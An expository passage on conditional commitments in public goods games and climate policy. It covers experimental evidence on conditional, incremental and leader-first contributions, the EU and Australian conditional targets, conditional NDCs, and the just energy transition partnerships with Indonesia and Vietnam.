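Suppose each of the four parties sends an organiser a promise such as "I give 10 if the total reaches 30". The organiser first assumes that every party gives. It then removes any party whose condition the total doesn't meet, recalculates the total, and repeats this until every remaining condition holds.

If A, B, C and D would each give 10, and A asks for a total of at least 20, B for 30, and C and D for 40, all four give. If D promises nothing, the other three can reach only 30, which is too little for C. Without C the total is 20, which is too little for B, and the remaining 10 is too little for A, so nobody gives.

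Sometimes more than one set of contributions is consistent with everyone's promises. Suppose A, B and C will each give if the total reaches 30, and D will give if it reaches 40. If only A, B and C give, the total is 30, which meets their conditions but not D's, so nobody breaks a promise. If all four give, the total is 40, which meets every condition. The organiser's procedure selects the larger set, and each party ends with 16. As long as no party promises less when the others give more, there is always one largest set, because combining two consistent sets can only raise the total. Six of the 44 students in Zurich did promise less when others gave more.

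D would have done better here by promising nothing, because A, B and C would still have given 30 and D would have ended with 22. They could have prevented this by asking for 40, because D would then have ended with 10 if it refused.

Reischmann (2015), in *The Conditional Contribution Mechanism for the Provision of Public Goods*, calls a promise exploitable if it could oblige a party to give and leave that party worse off than it is now. Reischmann proves that if parties avoid such promises and never switch to one that immediately makes them worse off, the only stable outcomes are those in which nobody could gain without someone else losing. These include full participation, but also an outcome in which three of four parties give and the fourth free rides.

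Unlike a fixed threshold, this approach does not require anyone to know beforehand which parties are willing. If D gains nothing from the project, a threshold of four will always fail, whereas A, B and C can lower their conditions from 40 to 30 in the next round. But D can also get them to do this by pretending to be unwilling.

Parties that can give any amount need to make two offers each. Suppose all four say "I give 1 if the total reaches 4". Each ends with 10.6, and none can improve on this alone. A party that raised its contribution to 2 would end with 10, and one that replaced its offer with "2 if the total reaches 8" would cancel the existing deal. But each can safely add "or 10 if the total reaches 40" to its first offer. Nothing changes until the last party adds this, and then everyone gives 10.

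### Conditional promises against voluntary giving

*Conditional vs. Voluntary Contribution Mechanism* (Reischmann 2015) tested the rule on 195 people in fixed groups of five. In each of 20 rounds, everyone had 10 points to give or keep, and the return was 0.6. Some groups made conditional promises, while others chose whether to give. The table shows the share who gave in the last ten rounds, counting only people who benefited from the project.

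| | Conditional promises | Voluntary giving |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone benefits, and everyone knows it | 93% | 60% |
| Each person has a 20% chance of not benefiting, and knows only their own type | 81% | 53% |

The two methods produced similar contributions at first, but voluntary giving then declined. When everyone benefited, at least four of the five members gave in every conditional group in each of the last four rounds. When some might not benefit, giving collapsed in several groups near the end, partly because people tried to free ride on a working arrangement, which caused the others' conditions to fail.

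Only about half of the promises were as careful as the theory assumes, so people reached the predicted outcomes without closely following the predicted behaviour. The return of 0.6 made the task easier than in the four-party example, since two people could already gain by giving together. In *The conditional contribution mechanism for repeated public goods*, Oechssler, Reischmann and Sofianos (2019) let people give any amount and make two offers. Almost 80 per cent of outcomes were efficient when people knew one another's returns, and they gave significantly more than under voluntary giving.

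In *Conditional Commitments and Cooperation in Public Goods*, Gürdal, Gürerk and colleagues (2022) tested a simpler promise with the same group size and return as the four-party example. In each of ten rounds, 96 students in Istanbul said whether they consented to an agreement and what they would give if it failed. If all four members of a group consented, each gave a fixed amount, which was all 20 of their points in half of the groups and 10 in the rest.

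About 80 per cent consented at first under both versions. But 10 of the 12 groups with the full commitment reached agreement in more than half of the rounds, compared with 5 of the 12 with the half commitment. Some people who refused the half commitment offered to give more than it required, apparently to show that the group could do better. A modest target can therefore lose the support of the most willing parties. Every group in the experiment was offered an agreement, so we can't tell how much the agreement itself raised giving.

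### Writing the conditions into national law

In *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments*, Heitzig, Oechssler and colleagues (2023) propose that countries make conditional promises through their own laws. They took the idea from a compact among US states, which promise to give their presidential electors to the winner of the national popular vote once enough states have joined.

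In one example, country A passes a law offering 1 tonne of cuts for every 2 tonnes cut worldwide, up to 10 billion tonnes of carbon a year. Countries B, C and D then each offer 8 billion if the world total reaches 30 billion. The four offers add up to 34 billion, so all become binding at once without a treaty. The numbers are illustrative, since the world emits far less than 34 billion tonnes of carbon a year. A later law could add a different kind of action, such as a payment into a fund if another country lowers a tariff.

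Heitzig and colleagues call these schedules conditional commitment functions. They can rise in steps or smoothly, as long as they never fall when others do more. Suppose each of the four parties promises to match the average of the other three, up to its own maximum. The largest outcome consistent with all four promises has each party giving the lowest of the four maximums, as under the lowest-proposal rule.

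But if each promises only 90 per cent of the others' average, the promises can all be kept only if everyone gives zero, because whoever gives most can't be giving less than the others' average. Most conditional cooperators in Zurich fell short of matching the others in roughly this way. One unconditional promise fixes this. If A gives 10 regardless, the other three have to give 7.5 each, and A ends with 13.

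In a 2019 paper, Heitzig proved that the outcomes no group of parties would want to abandon together are also the ones no group could improve on by acting on its own. Simulations have been less convincing. In a simple game, computer agents that learned by trial and error did better with the schedules than without them, but did not reach the predicted outcomes. Results in a fuller climate model were mixed. All the simulations assumed that countries comply. In practice, a parliament can repeal its law, so how firm the promise is depends on the country's courts and politics.

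### Refunds, and payments if the target is missed

Fundraisers often use an assurance contract, in which the organiser refunds every pledge if the total misses its target. In 1989, the economists Mark Bagnoli and Barton Lipman showed that, in theory, people under such a contract will fund a project whenever it is worth its cost, provided they know how much each of them values it.

A contract that collects 10 units from each of the four parties and refunds them unless all four sign works like a threshold of four. A party that expects someone else to refuse gains nothing by signing, because it ends with 10 either way. In 1998 the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed that the organiser break this tie by paying the signers if the contract fails. If the payment is 1 unit, a signer ends with 16 if everyone signs and 11 if anyone refuses, while a party that refuses ends with 10. Signing is then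 better whatever the others do. If all four see this, they sign and the organiser pays nothing.

The payment has to be less than 6, or the signers would gain more from failure than from success. A payment for failure also can't persuade the fourth party to sign a contract that needs only three signatures, because the contract can succeed without the fourth party, which can then free ride.

### Approving pledges before they bind

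Parties may find it hard to write a condition for every possible outcome. They can instead announce pledges, see what the others have offered, and then vote on whether all the pledges should take effect. Lippert and Tremewan (2021) tested this in *Pledge-and-review in the laboratory* with pairs of people who had 12 units each and a return of 0.75. If either person voted no, both kept their 12 units.

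People gave an average of 5.5 units with the vote and 2.6 without it, even counting rejected pledges as zero. Contributions also held up over 20 rounds with changing partners. Standard theory predicted little improvement, because a veto protects a party from a loss but not from an unequal deal. If one person pledges 12 and the other 6, the first ends with 13.5 and the second with 19.5. The first can punish the second by rejecting the deal, but gives up 1.5 to do so. About 6 per cent of votes were costly rejections of this kind, and the risk of one may have deterred low pledges.

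The vote helped less when the players had unequal alternatives. In two other versions, a failed deal left each person with either 6 or 18 units, chosen at random. Average contributions in these versions were 3.5 and 3.3, not clearly higher than without a vote. Real negotiators usually have unequal alternatives, so the more favourable result probably overstates how much an approval vote would help them.

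### Why small steps can help

In 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling described two people who would each give a large sum to the Red Cross if the other did too. He suggested that they take turns giving small amounts, so that neither risks more than one instalment. In the four-party example, a party that gives all 10 units and finds that nobody else has given loses 6. If it gives 1 unit first, it loses only 0.6 before it can stop.

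Suppose the parties give one unit at a time and everyone stops as soon as anyone skips a step. A party that skips a step gains 0.6 but loses 0.6 for every step that would have followed. A selfish party will therefore skip the last step, because nothing follows it. If the others expect this, they have reason to skip the step before, and so on back to the start.

In theory, the parties can avoid this with steps that shrink but never end, such as 4 units, then 2.4, then 1.44. As long as each step is more than half the size of the previous one, the later steps together are worth more than a party can gain by skipping the current one. Real parties can't take infinitely many steps, but they can avoid announcing which will be the last.

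In *Incremental Commitment and Reciprocity in a Real-Time Public Goods Game*, Kurzban, McCabe and colleagues (2001) gave groups of five students 90 seconds in each round to add tokens to a shared account while watching what the others gave. Over ten rounds, contributions fell when students could also take tokens back but stayed fairly stable when they couldn't. The average contribution across all rounds was not significantly higher when students couldn't take tokens back.

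A second experiment showed players only the lowest contribution in their group. With no withdrawals, three of the five groups reached between 60 and 100 per cent of the maximum, and the other two fell below 10 per cent. In the successful groups, players kept their contributions about one token above the lowest. If everyone had only matched it, nobody could have started. In one failed group, a player gave nothing in seven of the ten rounds, which kept the lowest visible contribution at zero.

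Each version had only five groups, so these results are suggestive at best. *Cycles of Conditional Cooperation in a Real-Time Voluntary Contribution Mechanism* reports a similar experiment in which only about a fifth of group plays showed people waiting for others before adding more.

### Frequent steps work better than a ratchet

*More frequent commitments promote cooperation, ratcheting does not* (Gallier, Ockenfels and Sturm, 2024) provides stronger evidence from 92 groups of four. Each person received 100 units in each of five rounds, and the return on contributions was 0.5. Some groups made one decision per round, while others made five and could add to their contributions each time. Half of the groups also faced a ratchet rule, under which nobody could give less than in the previous round. The Paris Agreement has a similar rule for successive climate pledges.

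| Average contribution per round | One decision | Five decisions |
|---|---|---|
| No ratchet | 31.5 | 59.5 |
| Ratchet | 28.7 | 58.4 |

Making five decisions nearly doubled contributions, but the ratchet made no significant difference. With one decision per round, people facing a ratchet gave 20.9 units in the first round, compared with 46.4 without it. They evidently feared committing to a level that others wouldn't match. By the last round they were giving 35.6, compared with 11.1 without the ratchet, so it might have raised total contributions in a longer game. But people who expected a longer game might have started even lower.

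In the groups that made five decisions, nobody could take back units already given during a round, so people can cooperate even when past contributions are locked in. A ratchet also requires a party to keep giving at the same level after others have stopped, which removes the protection small steps are supposed to provide.

In *Collective minimum contributions to counteract the ratchet effect*, Alt, Gallier and colleagues (2022) had each group set a minimum contribution by the lowest-proposal rule before each five-round game. The table shows how far contributions rose from the selfish level (0 per cent) towards the best level for the group (100 per cent).

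| Rules | Cooperation |
|---|---|
| No ratchet or minimum | 38.1% |
| Ratchet only | 24.5% |
| Ratchet and a non-binding minimum | 34.4% |
| Ratchet and a binding minimum | 49.3% |

The binding minimum doubled cooperation compared with the ratchet alone. The non-binding minimum had no statistically significant effect overall. It worked about as well as the binding one in the first game, but cooperation then declined as people saw others give less than the minimum. By the fifth game, the average contribution was below the agreed minimum. No group had a binding minimum without a ratchet, so the ratchet may still have been holding cooperation back.

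### Which design to use

Individual schedules suit groups whose members don't know one another's limits, and actions that a party can't easily divide, such as signing a treaty or closing a plant. The parties need an organiser they trust to keep the promises sealed until a deadline and then apply the rule. If they publish their promises instead, anyone can calculate the result, but the last party to publish can see whether the others will go ahead without it. The conditions have to use measures the organiser can compare.

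Small steps suit actions that parties can divide and others can observe quickly, such as monthly payments or retiring weapons in batches. The time needed to check each step limits the pace. If each inspection takes six months, ten steps take five years. Small steps offer little protection if a party can easily undo its earlier ones, or if skipping a single step could give it a decisive lead. They also don't remove the problem of who moves first, although the parties can reduce it by making the first step conditional on everyone's signature.

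## Pledges conditional on other countries' targets or on climate finance

Governments have made conditional climate pledges since at least 2007, but no organiser has collected them and worked out which can take effect together. Some pledges depend on how much other countries cut, and many more depend on money from richer countries. The government that made the pledge has usually also decided whether others have met its condition.

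### The European Union's offer of 30 per cent

In 2007 EU leaders promised to cut emissions to 20 per cent below 1990 levels by 2020, whatever other countries did. They offered to raise the cut to 30 per cent if other developed countries committed to "comparable emission reductions" and the more advanced developing countries contributed "adequately", according to a Commission briefing from 2010 on EUbusiness. Only the 20 per cent target became EU law.

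The wording varied over the next three years without becoming more exact. The European Commission (2009) asked developing countries for "appropriate contributions". Ed Miliband, then Britain's climate secretary, said others had to show "similar ambition", as edie reported. The draft letter to the UN quoted in Insurance Journal's *European Union Maintains Current Carbon Emissions Offer* (2010) went back to "comparable" and "adequately". None of these versions gave a number, so a country that wanted the EU to move to 30 per cent could not tell what it had to do.

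"Comparable" is hard to define partly because comparisons between targets depend on the base year. The table converts the EU's firm target and the US target between base years, using approximate figures.

| Target for 2020 | Cut measured from 1990 | Cut measured from 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| European Union: 20% below 1990 | 20% | 14% |
| United States: 17% below 2005 | 4% | 17% |

The EU's pledge was five times as large as the United States' when measured against 1990 emissions, but smaller when measured against 2005 emissions. Measuring from 1990 counts cuts that Europe had already made, and American emissions were close to their peak in 2005.

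No outside body was responsible for deciding whether other countries had done enough to trigger the EU's 30 per cent offer. In May 2010 the European Commission wrote that they clearly had not. Two years later the European Union (2012) based its numbers for the Kyoto Protocol's second commitment period on the 20 per cent target. It again listed 30 per cent as a conditional offer, but never adopted it. The EU had no deadline for deciding, so the offer lost value each year as the time left to plan a much deeper cut for 2020 ran out.

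### Australia's range of 5, 15 or 25 per cent

Australia was far more specific. It promised unconditionally to cut emissions to 5 per cent below 2000 levels by 2020, and published separate tests for deeper cuts. The Climate Change Authority, a public body that advises the Australian government, applied those tests in its *Targets and Progress Review Final Report* (2014). The table gives the main conditions, with greenhouse gas concentrations in parts per million (ppm).

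| Australian target | Main conditions | Verdict in 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Above 5% | Clear and credible targets or actions from the major emitters; clear accounting rules | Met |
| 15% | Advanced economies together cut 15–25% below 1990; the world is on track for 510–540 ppm | Unclear |
| 25% | Advanced economies together cut at least 25% below 1990; the world is on track for 450 ppm or less | Not met |

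It was unclear whether the conditions for the 15 per cent target had been met. The Authority cited an estimate that the advanced economies' pledges amounted to a cut of 12 to 18 per cent, so the total could fall either side of the required minimum. Studies projected a concentration of about 550 ppm, just above the limit, but they were so uncertain that the Authority could not rule out 540 ppm. The eventual concentration also depends heavily on emissions after 2020, which were still unknown in 2014. The Authority accepted that readers could legitimately reach different conclusions.

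The condition for going above 5 per cent was the easiest to meet, but four business groups, including the Business Council of Australia, argued that other countries had not met it, mainly because advanced economies had not made commitments comparable to Australia's. The Authority replied that this requirement applied to the 15 per cent target. It also encountered people who wrongly believed that the conditions required a legally binding treaty.

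The favourable verdict on the first test did not oblige Australia to raise its target. Under the policy, Australia would not go above 5 per cent *until* others had met the conditions. This ruled out an early increase but did not commit Australia to a later one. The Authority thought that 15 per cent, plus credit carried over from the Kyoto period, would be broadly comparable with what other key countries were doing. The government was able to keep the target at 5 per cent without breaking its pledge, and it did.

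Other countries had also made their higher targets conditional. Norway had offered 30 per cent, or 40 if its conditions were met, and New Zealand 5 per cent, or 10 to 20. In the estimate of 12 to 18 per cent, the lower figure is probably for every country staying at its lower target and the higher figure for every country moving up. If so, the advanced economies would have met their part of Australia's test for 15 per cent by all moving up together, and each country that stayed at its lower target made it easier for the others to stay at theirs. An organiser who began by assuming that everyone moved up, as in the procedure for matching conditional promises, could have discovered that this part of the test would be met. Australia's test for 25 per cent would still have failed, because even 18 per cent was well short of what it required.

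### Pledges that depend on money

Under the Paris Agreement, a country's climate pledge is called a nationally determined contribution, or NDC. Many developing countries give two targets, one they will meet alone and a higher one, called a conditional NDC, that depends on foreign finance, technology or training.

Indonesia used this form before the Paris Agreement. It promised that its 2020 emissions would be 26 per cent below "business as usual", its forecast of emissions without new policies, and said in its national plan that it could reach 41 per cent with international support. A cut equal to 15 per cent of the forecast therefore depended on other countries. Indonesia's 2022 NDC kept this form for 2030, with cuts of 31.89 per cent alone and 43.2 per cent with support. As with matched cuts, a government that writes its own forecast has a reason to exaggerate it.

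Pauw, Castro and colleagues (2020), in *Conditional nationally determined contributions in the Paris Agreement*, analysed all 168 NDCs then submitted. Their summary for Climate Policy, *Uncertainty about conditional NDCs heightens risks to the Paris Agreement* (2019), reports that in 136 of them, some or all of the pledge depended on support. They found that countries often defined the conditions poorly, and an earlier commentary by Pauw and others had found too little detail on costs and financing. Without that detail, a donor can't tell how much to pay or which emissions cuts the money would fund.

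The rules for writing NDCs that governments agreed at Katowice in 2018 did not help, because they left conditions out altogether.

### How much depends on the conditions

Two estimates from 2026 show how much the conditional pledges would add worldwide. One is the UN climate secretariat's synthesis of pledges from 154 countries, reported in Geo News' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed*. The other is in *The new NDCs for 2035* by PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency.

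| Cut in world emissions by 2035, from 2019 | Unconditional pledges only | With conditional pledges |
|---|---|---|
| UN climate secretariat | 6% | 9% |
| PBL | 8–9% | 11–12% |

The two teams counted different sets of pledges, but both found that the conditional part amounts to about three percentage points. That is roughly 1.6 billion tonnes a year, based on the 2019 world emissions of 52.6 billion tonnes given in UNFCCC's *2023 NDC Synthesis Report* (2023).

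The conditional pledges would cut emissions by a large amount but close only a small part of the emissions gap. The UN Environment Programme's 2026 Emissions Gap Report estimates that carrying out every pledge in full would cut emissions by 11 to 15 per cent between 2025 and 2035, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). The best path still available for 1.5°C, on which temperatures overshoot before coming back down, requires a 45 per cent cut. The report's summary, reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), puts the remaining gap in 2035 at 16 billion tonnes a year for that path and 6 billion for staying below 2°C, even if countries meet all their conditional targets. The conditional pledges would therefore close about a tenth of the gap for 1.5°C and a fifth of the gap for 2°C.

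At Baku in 2024, governments set a goal of at least $300 billion a year in climate finance for developing countries by 2035. The total in 2024 was $136.7 billion, according to the European Commission's *EU finance for climate action*. If the whole increase of about $163 billion went to the conditional cuts, it would provide roughly $100 per tonne, enough to pay for many kinds of cut. But a good part of the increase will go to adapting to climate change instead, and much climate finance is loans that the recipients have to repay.

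Countries' own plans suggest a much higher cost. Pauw and colleagues calculated that the earlier goal of $100 billion a year would cover only about 23 per cent of the cost of the partly conditional NDCs, which implies a total of more than $400 billion a year. Those plans include adaptation and are now out of date, so this total isn't directly comparable with the lower estimate. Without a cost estimate for each conditional target, nobody can tell which figure is more accurate.

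Another weakness of the Baku goal as a response to these conditions is that it sets a collective total without specifying what each donor owes each country. Donors could reach $300 billion while a particular country received nothing for its higher target. Each donor can also leave the others to meet the total, which is the free-rider problem again.

### Is the condition a fair claim or a free target?

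The case for conditional NDCs is that poor countries did little to cause climate change and can least afford to prevent it. A country that would lose even if everyone cut emissions, like the party with the 0.2 return in the four-party example, can use a conditional NDC to ask for a side payment.

Sceptics can argue that a government gains by announcing a 41 per cent emissions cut when it intends 26 per cent. The higher number appears in UN totals and speeches, and the government can blame donors if it misses the target.

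The least developed countries and small island states attach conditions more often than other countries do, which is some evidence that the conditions reflect need. The vagueness of the conditions is weak evidence of bad faith, because costing a national energy plan takes expertise that many poor governments lack. Pauw and colleagues recommend that donors help pay for it.

A better test would be whether governments make the extra cuts once the money arrives, but the pledges give the least information about that. Across nearly all income groups, more countries had received climate aid than had made their NDCs conditional on it, according to Devpolicy Blog's *Conditions (and risks) attached* (2019). Donors were evidently not using the conditions to decide whom to pay. Upper-middle-income countries had the widest gap between what they requested and what they received. They can also best afford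 to fund some of the cuts themselves, so it is more reasonable to be suspicious of their conditions than of a small island's.

The claim is probably fair for many countries. But as most governments have worded it, it also protects both recipients and donors from blame. A recipient can always say that support was inadequate, and nobody can show that a particular donor withheld the money that would have made the difference.

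### When donors named a sum: Indonesia and Vietnam

In a just energy transition partnership, a group of richer countries and private banks offers a developing country finance for a stated change in its power sector. Indonesia's partnership, announced in November 2022, offered $20 billion over three to five years, about half of it private. Indonesia agreed that its power sector's emissions would peak by 2030 at no more than 290 million tonnes, and that renewables would supply at least 34 per cent of its electricity by then.

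This plan was much clearer than a typical conditional NDC because it named the donors, the sum and the target. But it had not shut any coal plants by June 2026, according to *The broken promise of coal transition finance*, an opinion article in the Jakarta Post (Daley and Lawrie, 2026). One candidate for closure was Cirebon 1, the first pilot in an Asian Development Bank scheme for retiring coal plants early. Eco-Business' *Indonesia's Cirebon 1 coal power project highlights gaps in ADB's 'coal-to-clean' ETM* describes the plant's difficulties as typical of the obstacles to Indonesia's coal phase-out.

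Indonesia has not necessarily broken its promise, because its targets are due in 2030. But the United States, which had led the donors with Japan, withdrew in March 2025.

Vietnam's partnership offered $15.5 billion. *New report* (2026), by International Rivers, a campaign group that has monitored the deal for years, calls it a promising foundation but finds progress on financing critically insufficient. It estimates that the offer covers around 11 per cent of what Vietnam needs, which puts the full cost at about $140 billion. Vietnam's target is therefore only partly conditional on the offer, and the partners have to settle who will pay the rest.

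The headline sums also didn't show whether the plant closures or the money had to come first. Most of the money was loans and investment, which lenders approve project by project. The government has little reason to close a plant before it has the money, and lenders won't release the money until they have a project they want to fund. Each side can therefore wait for the other without breaking its promise. Paying a set amount for each plant that closes would at least let the two sides start with a single plant.

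### What a testable condition contains

The table contrasts wording of the kind governments have used with wording that an outsider could check on a stated date.

| Part of the condition | Hard to judge | Possible to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act | "Other developed countries" | A list of countries, or those with a stated share of emissions in a fixed table |
| How much | "Comparable reductions" | At least 25% below 1990, using emissions reported to the UN |
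| What support | "International support" | $2 billion in grants, paid into a named fund |
| By when | No date | 30 June 2028 |
| Who decides | The government that made the promise | A named auditor, who publishes a finding within 30 days |
| What follows | "Could reach 41 per cent" | The higher target takes effect on the day of the finding |

Australia's experience suggests that the number in the second row helps only if someone can observe it by the deadline. A condition should therefore refer to laws passed, money received or reported emissions, as the Paris Agreement's entry-into-force clause did, and not to forecasts of the atmosphere decades ahead.

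A finance condition could be as short as this: "If donors pay $2 billion in grants into the fund by 30 June 2028, the government will close coal plants A, B, C and D by the end of 2030. If they pay at least half, it will close A and B." Donors seldom pay exactly what they promised, and without the second sentence, a shortfall of one dollar would release the government from the whole pledge.

A precise condition has disadvantages for the government that sets it. Once the government names $2 billion, donors know its price and may try to negotiate a lower one, and if they pay, the government has to close the plants.

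## Whether to act first: does unilateral climate action bring others along

Indonesia's government and its lenders could each wait for the other because neither had agreed to go first. A country that wants others to cut emissions can avoid such a standoff by acting without conditions and hoping that they follow. It then pays for its cuts whether or not they do, and it can no longer offer those cuts in exchange for theirs. A conditional promise avoids both problems, but the country makes no cuts under it until others meet the condition, and until then nobody learns what the cuts cost or whether the policies work.

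In the four-party example, a party that gives first loses 0.6 on each unit. It breaks even only if each unit it gives leads the other three to add 1.5 units in total, or half a unit each. Purely selfish parties who know their payoffs would add nothing. Leading can therefore work only if it changes what the others know, what giving costs them, or how they feel about free riding.

### Why others might do less

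Hoel (1991) argued in *Global environmental problems* that when one country cuts its emissions first, others may respond by cutting theirs less. Each extra cut is usually worth less than the one before, so a country that benefits from a leader's cuts has less reason to make its own. In the two-country example used for matching, each country gives 4 of its 12 units without an agreement and gets a benefit of 64 (the units it keeps times the total given).

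If A commits to giving 6, B does best by giving 3. The total rises from 8 to 9, which is half the increase in A's contribution. A's benefit falls to 54, while B's rises to 81. If A cared only about its own benefit and could commit first, it would commit to giving nothing. B would then give 6, and A's benefit would be 72.

Acting first also weakens A's position in later negotiations. Suppose the two countries agree on the efficient total of 12 and split the gain equally. If they start from 4 each, both end with 72. If A has already committed to 6, B can get 81 without a deal, so A ends with 58.5 and B with 85.5. Hoel concluded that unilateral action at best reduces total emissions by less than the leader's own cut, and at worst increases them.

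Markets can undo part of a country's emissions cut even if no government decides to free ride. When a leader burns less coal and oil, the price of these fuels falls and other countries burn more, an effect called carbon leakage. Schwerhoff, Kornek and colleagues give a formula for this effect in *Leadership in Climate Change Mitigation*. If, for illustration, a 1 per cent fall in price leads producers to supply 1 per cent less and countries other than the leader to use 0.5 per cent more, a leader with a tenth of world emissions loses 31 per cent of its cut to increases elsewhere. A leader with half of world emissions loses 20 per cent, because fewer users remain outside its policy. If producers reduced supply by only 0.5 per cent, the smaller leader would lose 47 per cent.

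Factories can also move to countries with weaker rules, which does the most damage if production there emits more. A charge on the carbon emitted in making imports, such as the EU's, can discourage this, but it doesn't stop cheaper fuel from raising consumption abroad. It may also push exporting countries to price carbon themselves. They would be responding to a cost on their exports, much as countries outside the Montreal Protocol responded to its trade restrictions, so their response would be little evidence that setting an example works.

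### How a leader could bring others along

Schwerhoff and colleagues identify nine ways in which one country's cuts could affect emissions elsewhere.

| Channel | Emissions elsewhere | When the effect is strong |
|---|---|---|
| Free riding | Rise | The value of further cuts falls quickly as the total grows |
| Cheaper fossil fuel | Rise | Producers keep supplying almost as much at a lower price |
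| Relocation of industry | Rise | Other countries can expand production easily and emit more per unit |
| New technology | Fall | The leader is good at developing it |
| Lessons about policy | Fall | The leader designs policy well and resembles the others |
| Less uncertainty about costs | Fall | The others expect similar costs and dislike risk |
| Signalling | Fall | The leader knows something the others don't and can show it credibly |
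| Reciprocity | Fall | The others dislike unequal burdens |
| Imitation of a norm | Fall | The others respect the leader or see it as one of their own group |

In their model, a leader should keep cutting until the cost of one more unit equals

the benefit of one more unit × (1 + *r*),

where *r* is the number of units that others add in response. If *r* is −0.5, as in the two-country example, the leader gets half the benefit it paid for. If *r* is −1, others cancel the cut entirely.

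Six of the nine channels help, but that count does not show whether their combined effect outweighs that of the other three. Schwerhoff and colleagues found few estimates of the helpful effects and concluded that nobody could yet tell whether *r* is positive or negative. That is weaker than supporters of leadership would like, but it undermines the common assumption among economists that others will respond by doing less.

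New technology probably offers the best chance of a large effect, because it does not depend on goodwill. If early spending by one party in the four-party example reduced the cost of giving a unit from 1 to below 0.4, the other parties would give out of self-interest, and nobody would need a conditional promise. Schwerhoff and colleagues point to solar power, which was developed with support from leading countries before India made it central to its climate pledge. They also cite a 2013 study by Bosetti and De Cian, which found that leakage rises slightly at first, but the spread of technology later outweighs free riding and cheaper fuel.

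A country that makes its support for a new technology conditional delays this benefit. Waiting also gives it little protection, because the technology becomes useful to others only after somebody has paid to develop it.

### Leading by example in the laboratory

Experiments can separate the effect of setting an example from the effects of changes in technology and trade. *Leading-by-example* (Eisenkopf and Kölpin, 2023) pooled data from 14 public goods experiments in which one randomly chosen group member gave first and the others saw the amount before deciding. Eleven of the experiments also had groups without a leader, in which everyone decided at the same time.

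People gave an average of 38 per cent of their units in groups without a leader and 51 per cent in groups with one, where leaders gave 60 per cent and followers 48 per cent. The next table applies these averages to the four-party example, although the original groups had three to six members and their returns varied.

| | Gives | Ends with |
|---|---|---|
| Each member of a group without a leader | 3.8 | 12.3 |
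| Leader | 6.0 | 12.2 |
| Each follower | 4.8 | 13.3 |

Leaders here earn almost as much as they would if nobody led, but followers earn more. Each party would therefore like a leader but would prefer that someone else lead. The people in these groups gave more than a third of their units even without a leader, so countries that would otherwise give nothing might respond less to one.

Followers each gave about 0.7 units more for every extra unit the leader gave, which is more than the 0.5 each that a leader needs to break even. But this probably overstates the leader's influence, because the groups stayed together for 10 to 20 rounds and leaders were partly responding to their followers' generosity. Contributions fell over time with or without a leader. They were also 13 to 17 percentage points lower when the leader role rotated, which is discouraging for countries whose climate policy changes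 with each government.

Why people follow is less clear. In *Leading-by-example and signaling in voluntary contribution games*, Potters, Sefton and Vesterlund (2007) had 192 students in Nottingham play in pairs, with new partners each round. Each player could keep 40 pence or choose an option that paid both players 0, 30 or 60 pence. Choosing this option was in a player's own interest only when it paid 60 pence. When it paid 30, the player lost 10 pence by choosing it and the partner gained 30.

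When only the leader knew the amount, letting the follower see the leader's choice raised total contributions by 50 per cent. Followers copied a contribution about 81 per cent of the time and a refusal 92 per cent of the time. When the amount was 30 pence, a leader had to raise the chance that the follower would contribute by 33 percentage points to recover the 10 pence lost by contributing, and the actual increase was about 73 points. Leaders evidently expected followers to respond, because at 30 pence they contributed 75 per cent of the time when the follower could see their choice and 15 per cent when the follower could not.

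When both players knew the amount, leading had no effect on total contributions. Potters and colleagues conclude that their leaders succeeded by conveying information rather than by inspiring reciprocity. This conclusion seems to conflict with the pooled experiments, in which followers generally had nothing to learn about the returns. A likely explanation is that those groups stayed together, so leaders and followers had a reason to protect future cooperation, whereas the Nottingham pairs changed every round. Countries also deal with one another repeatedly, so one country's example might influence others even if they learn nothing new about climate policy from it.

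Leading by example has a weaker effect in some settings that resemble climate negotiations. Yu and Kocher (2020) found only a small effect when group members benefited unequally from the project, whether leaders volunteered or the experimenters chose them. Gürerk and co-authors found that giving leaders the power to reward or punish others raised contributions more than leading by example did. Leaders who had those powers did not raise contributions further by also setting an example.

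The effect also appears outside the laboratory. Jack and Recalde (2013), in *Local leadership and the voluntary provision of public goods*, ran an experiment in 52 rural Bolivian communities, where people could give money for environmental teaching materials in local schools. Contributions rose when elected local authorities gave first and publicly, partly because the leaders gave more than they did in private and partly because others followed large contributions. However, the communities had elected these leaders, and few governments have comparable standing abroad.

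A country can also lead by making conditional promises. Helland, Hovi and Sælen (2018), in *Climate Leadership by Conditional Commitments*, tested promises by one leader to three followers. A promise could raise contributions if it was credible, or if carrying it out made a substantial difference to the followers' welfare. Both effects appeared only when the leader did not gain disproportionately from the group's efforts. A promise may therefore be less persuasive if it comes from a country that expects to sell the technology everyone else will need.

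### How governments respond to one another

Governments seem to pay more attention to what others do than to what others promise. Rowan (2022), cited in *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change* (Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger 2023), found that countries made more ambitious pledges under the Paris Agreement when their trading partners adopted more climate policies, but not when those partners made more ambitious pledges. This pattern supports leading by action, but it does not prove that one country's policies caused another's pledges, because trading partners may face the same fuel prices or have access to the same new technology.

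Schwerhoff and colleagues cite research by Volden, which found that American states were more likely to copy a policy that had succeeded elsewhere. A leader whose policy fails could therefore discourage others by providing evidence against it. A later study by Shipan and Volden found that large American cities tended to innovate and smaller ones to follow.

### Do voters want their country to wait?

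When one country acts first on climate, another government might ignore its example because voters object to acting, or follow it because they feel their country is falling behind. Researchers disagree about how much voters care what other countries do.

Tingley and Tomz (2014) studied public opinion in 26 countries. According to Aklin and colleagues, the study found that people wanted their own country to do more when others did more, but found little evidence that they wanted it to do less when others did too little. If this is right, a country that acts first can raise support for climate action abroad, and one that lags does limited harm to that support. In experiments in France, Germany, Britain and the United States, Bechtel, Scheve and van Lieshout (2022) found that people demanded reciprocity more strongly, mainly because they wanted to divide the burden fairly. In other surveys,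 Scandinavians cared about reciprocity but North Americans mostly did not, and some Americans but hardly any Chinese respondents cooperated conditionally.

These studies asked about other countries' actions or effort. Aklin and colleagues tested conditional pledges directly in an October 2021 survey of more than 10,000 people in ten high-emitting countries. They asked each person how much their country should promise to cut emissions by 2030. Later they described another country's pledge, which was equal to, above or below that person's answer, and asked again.

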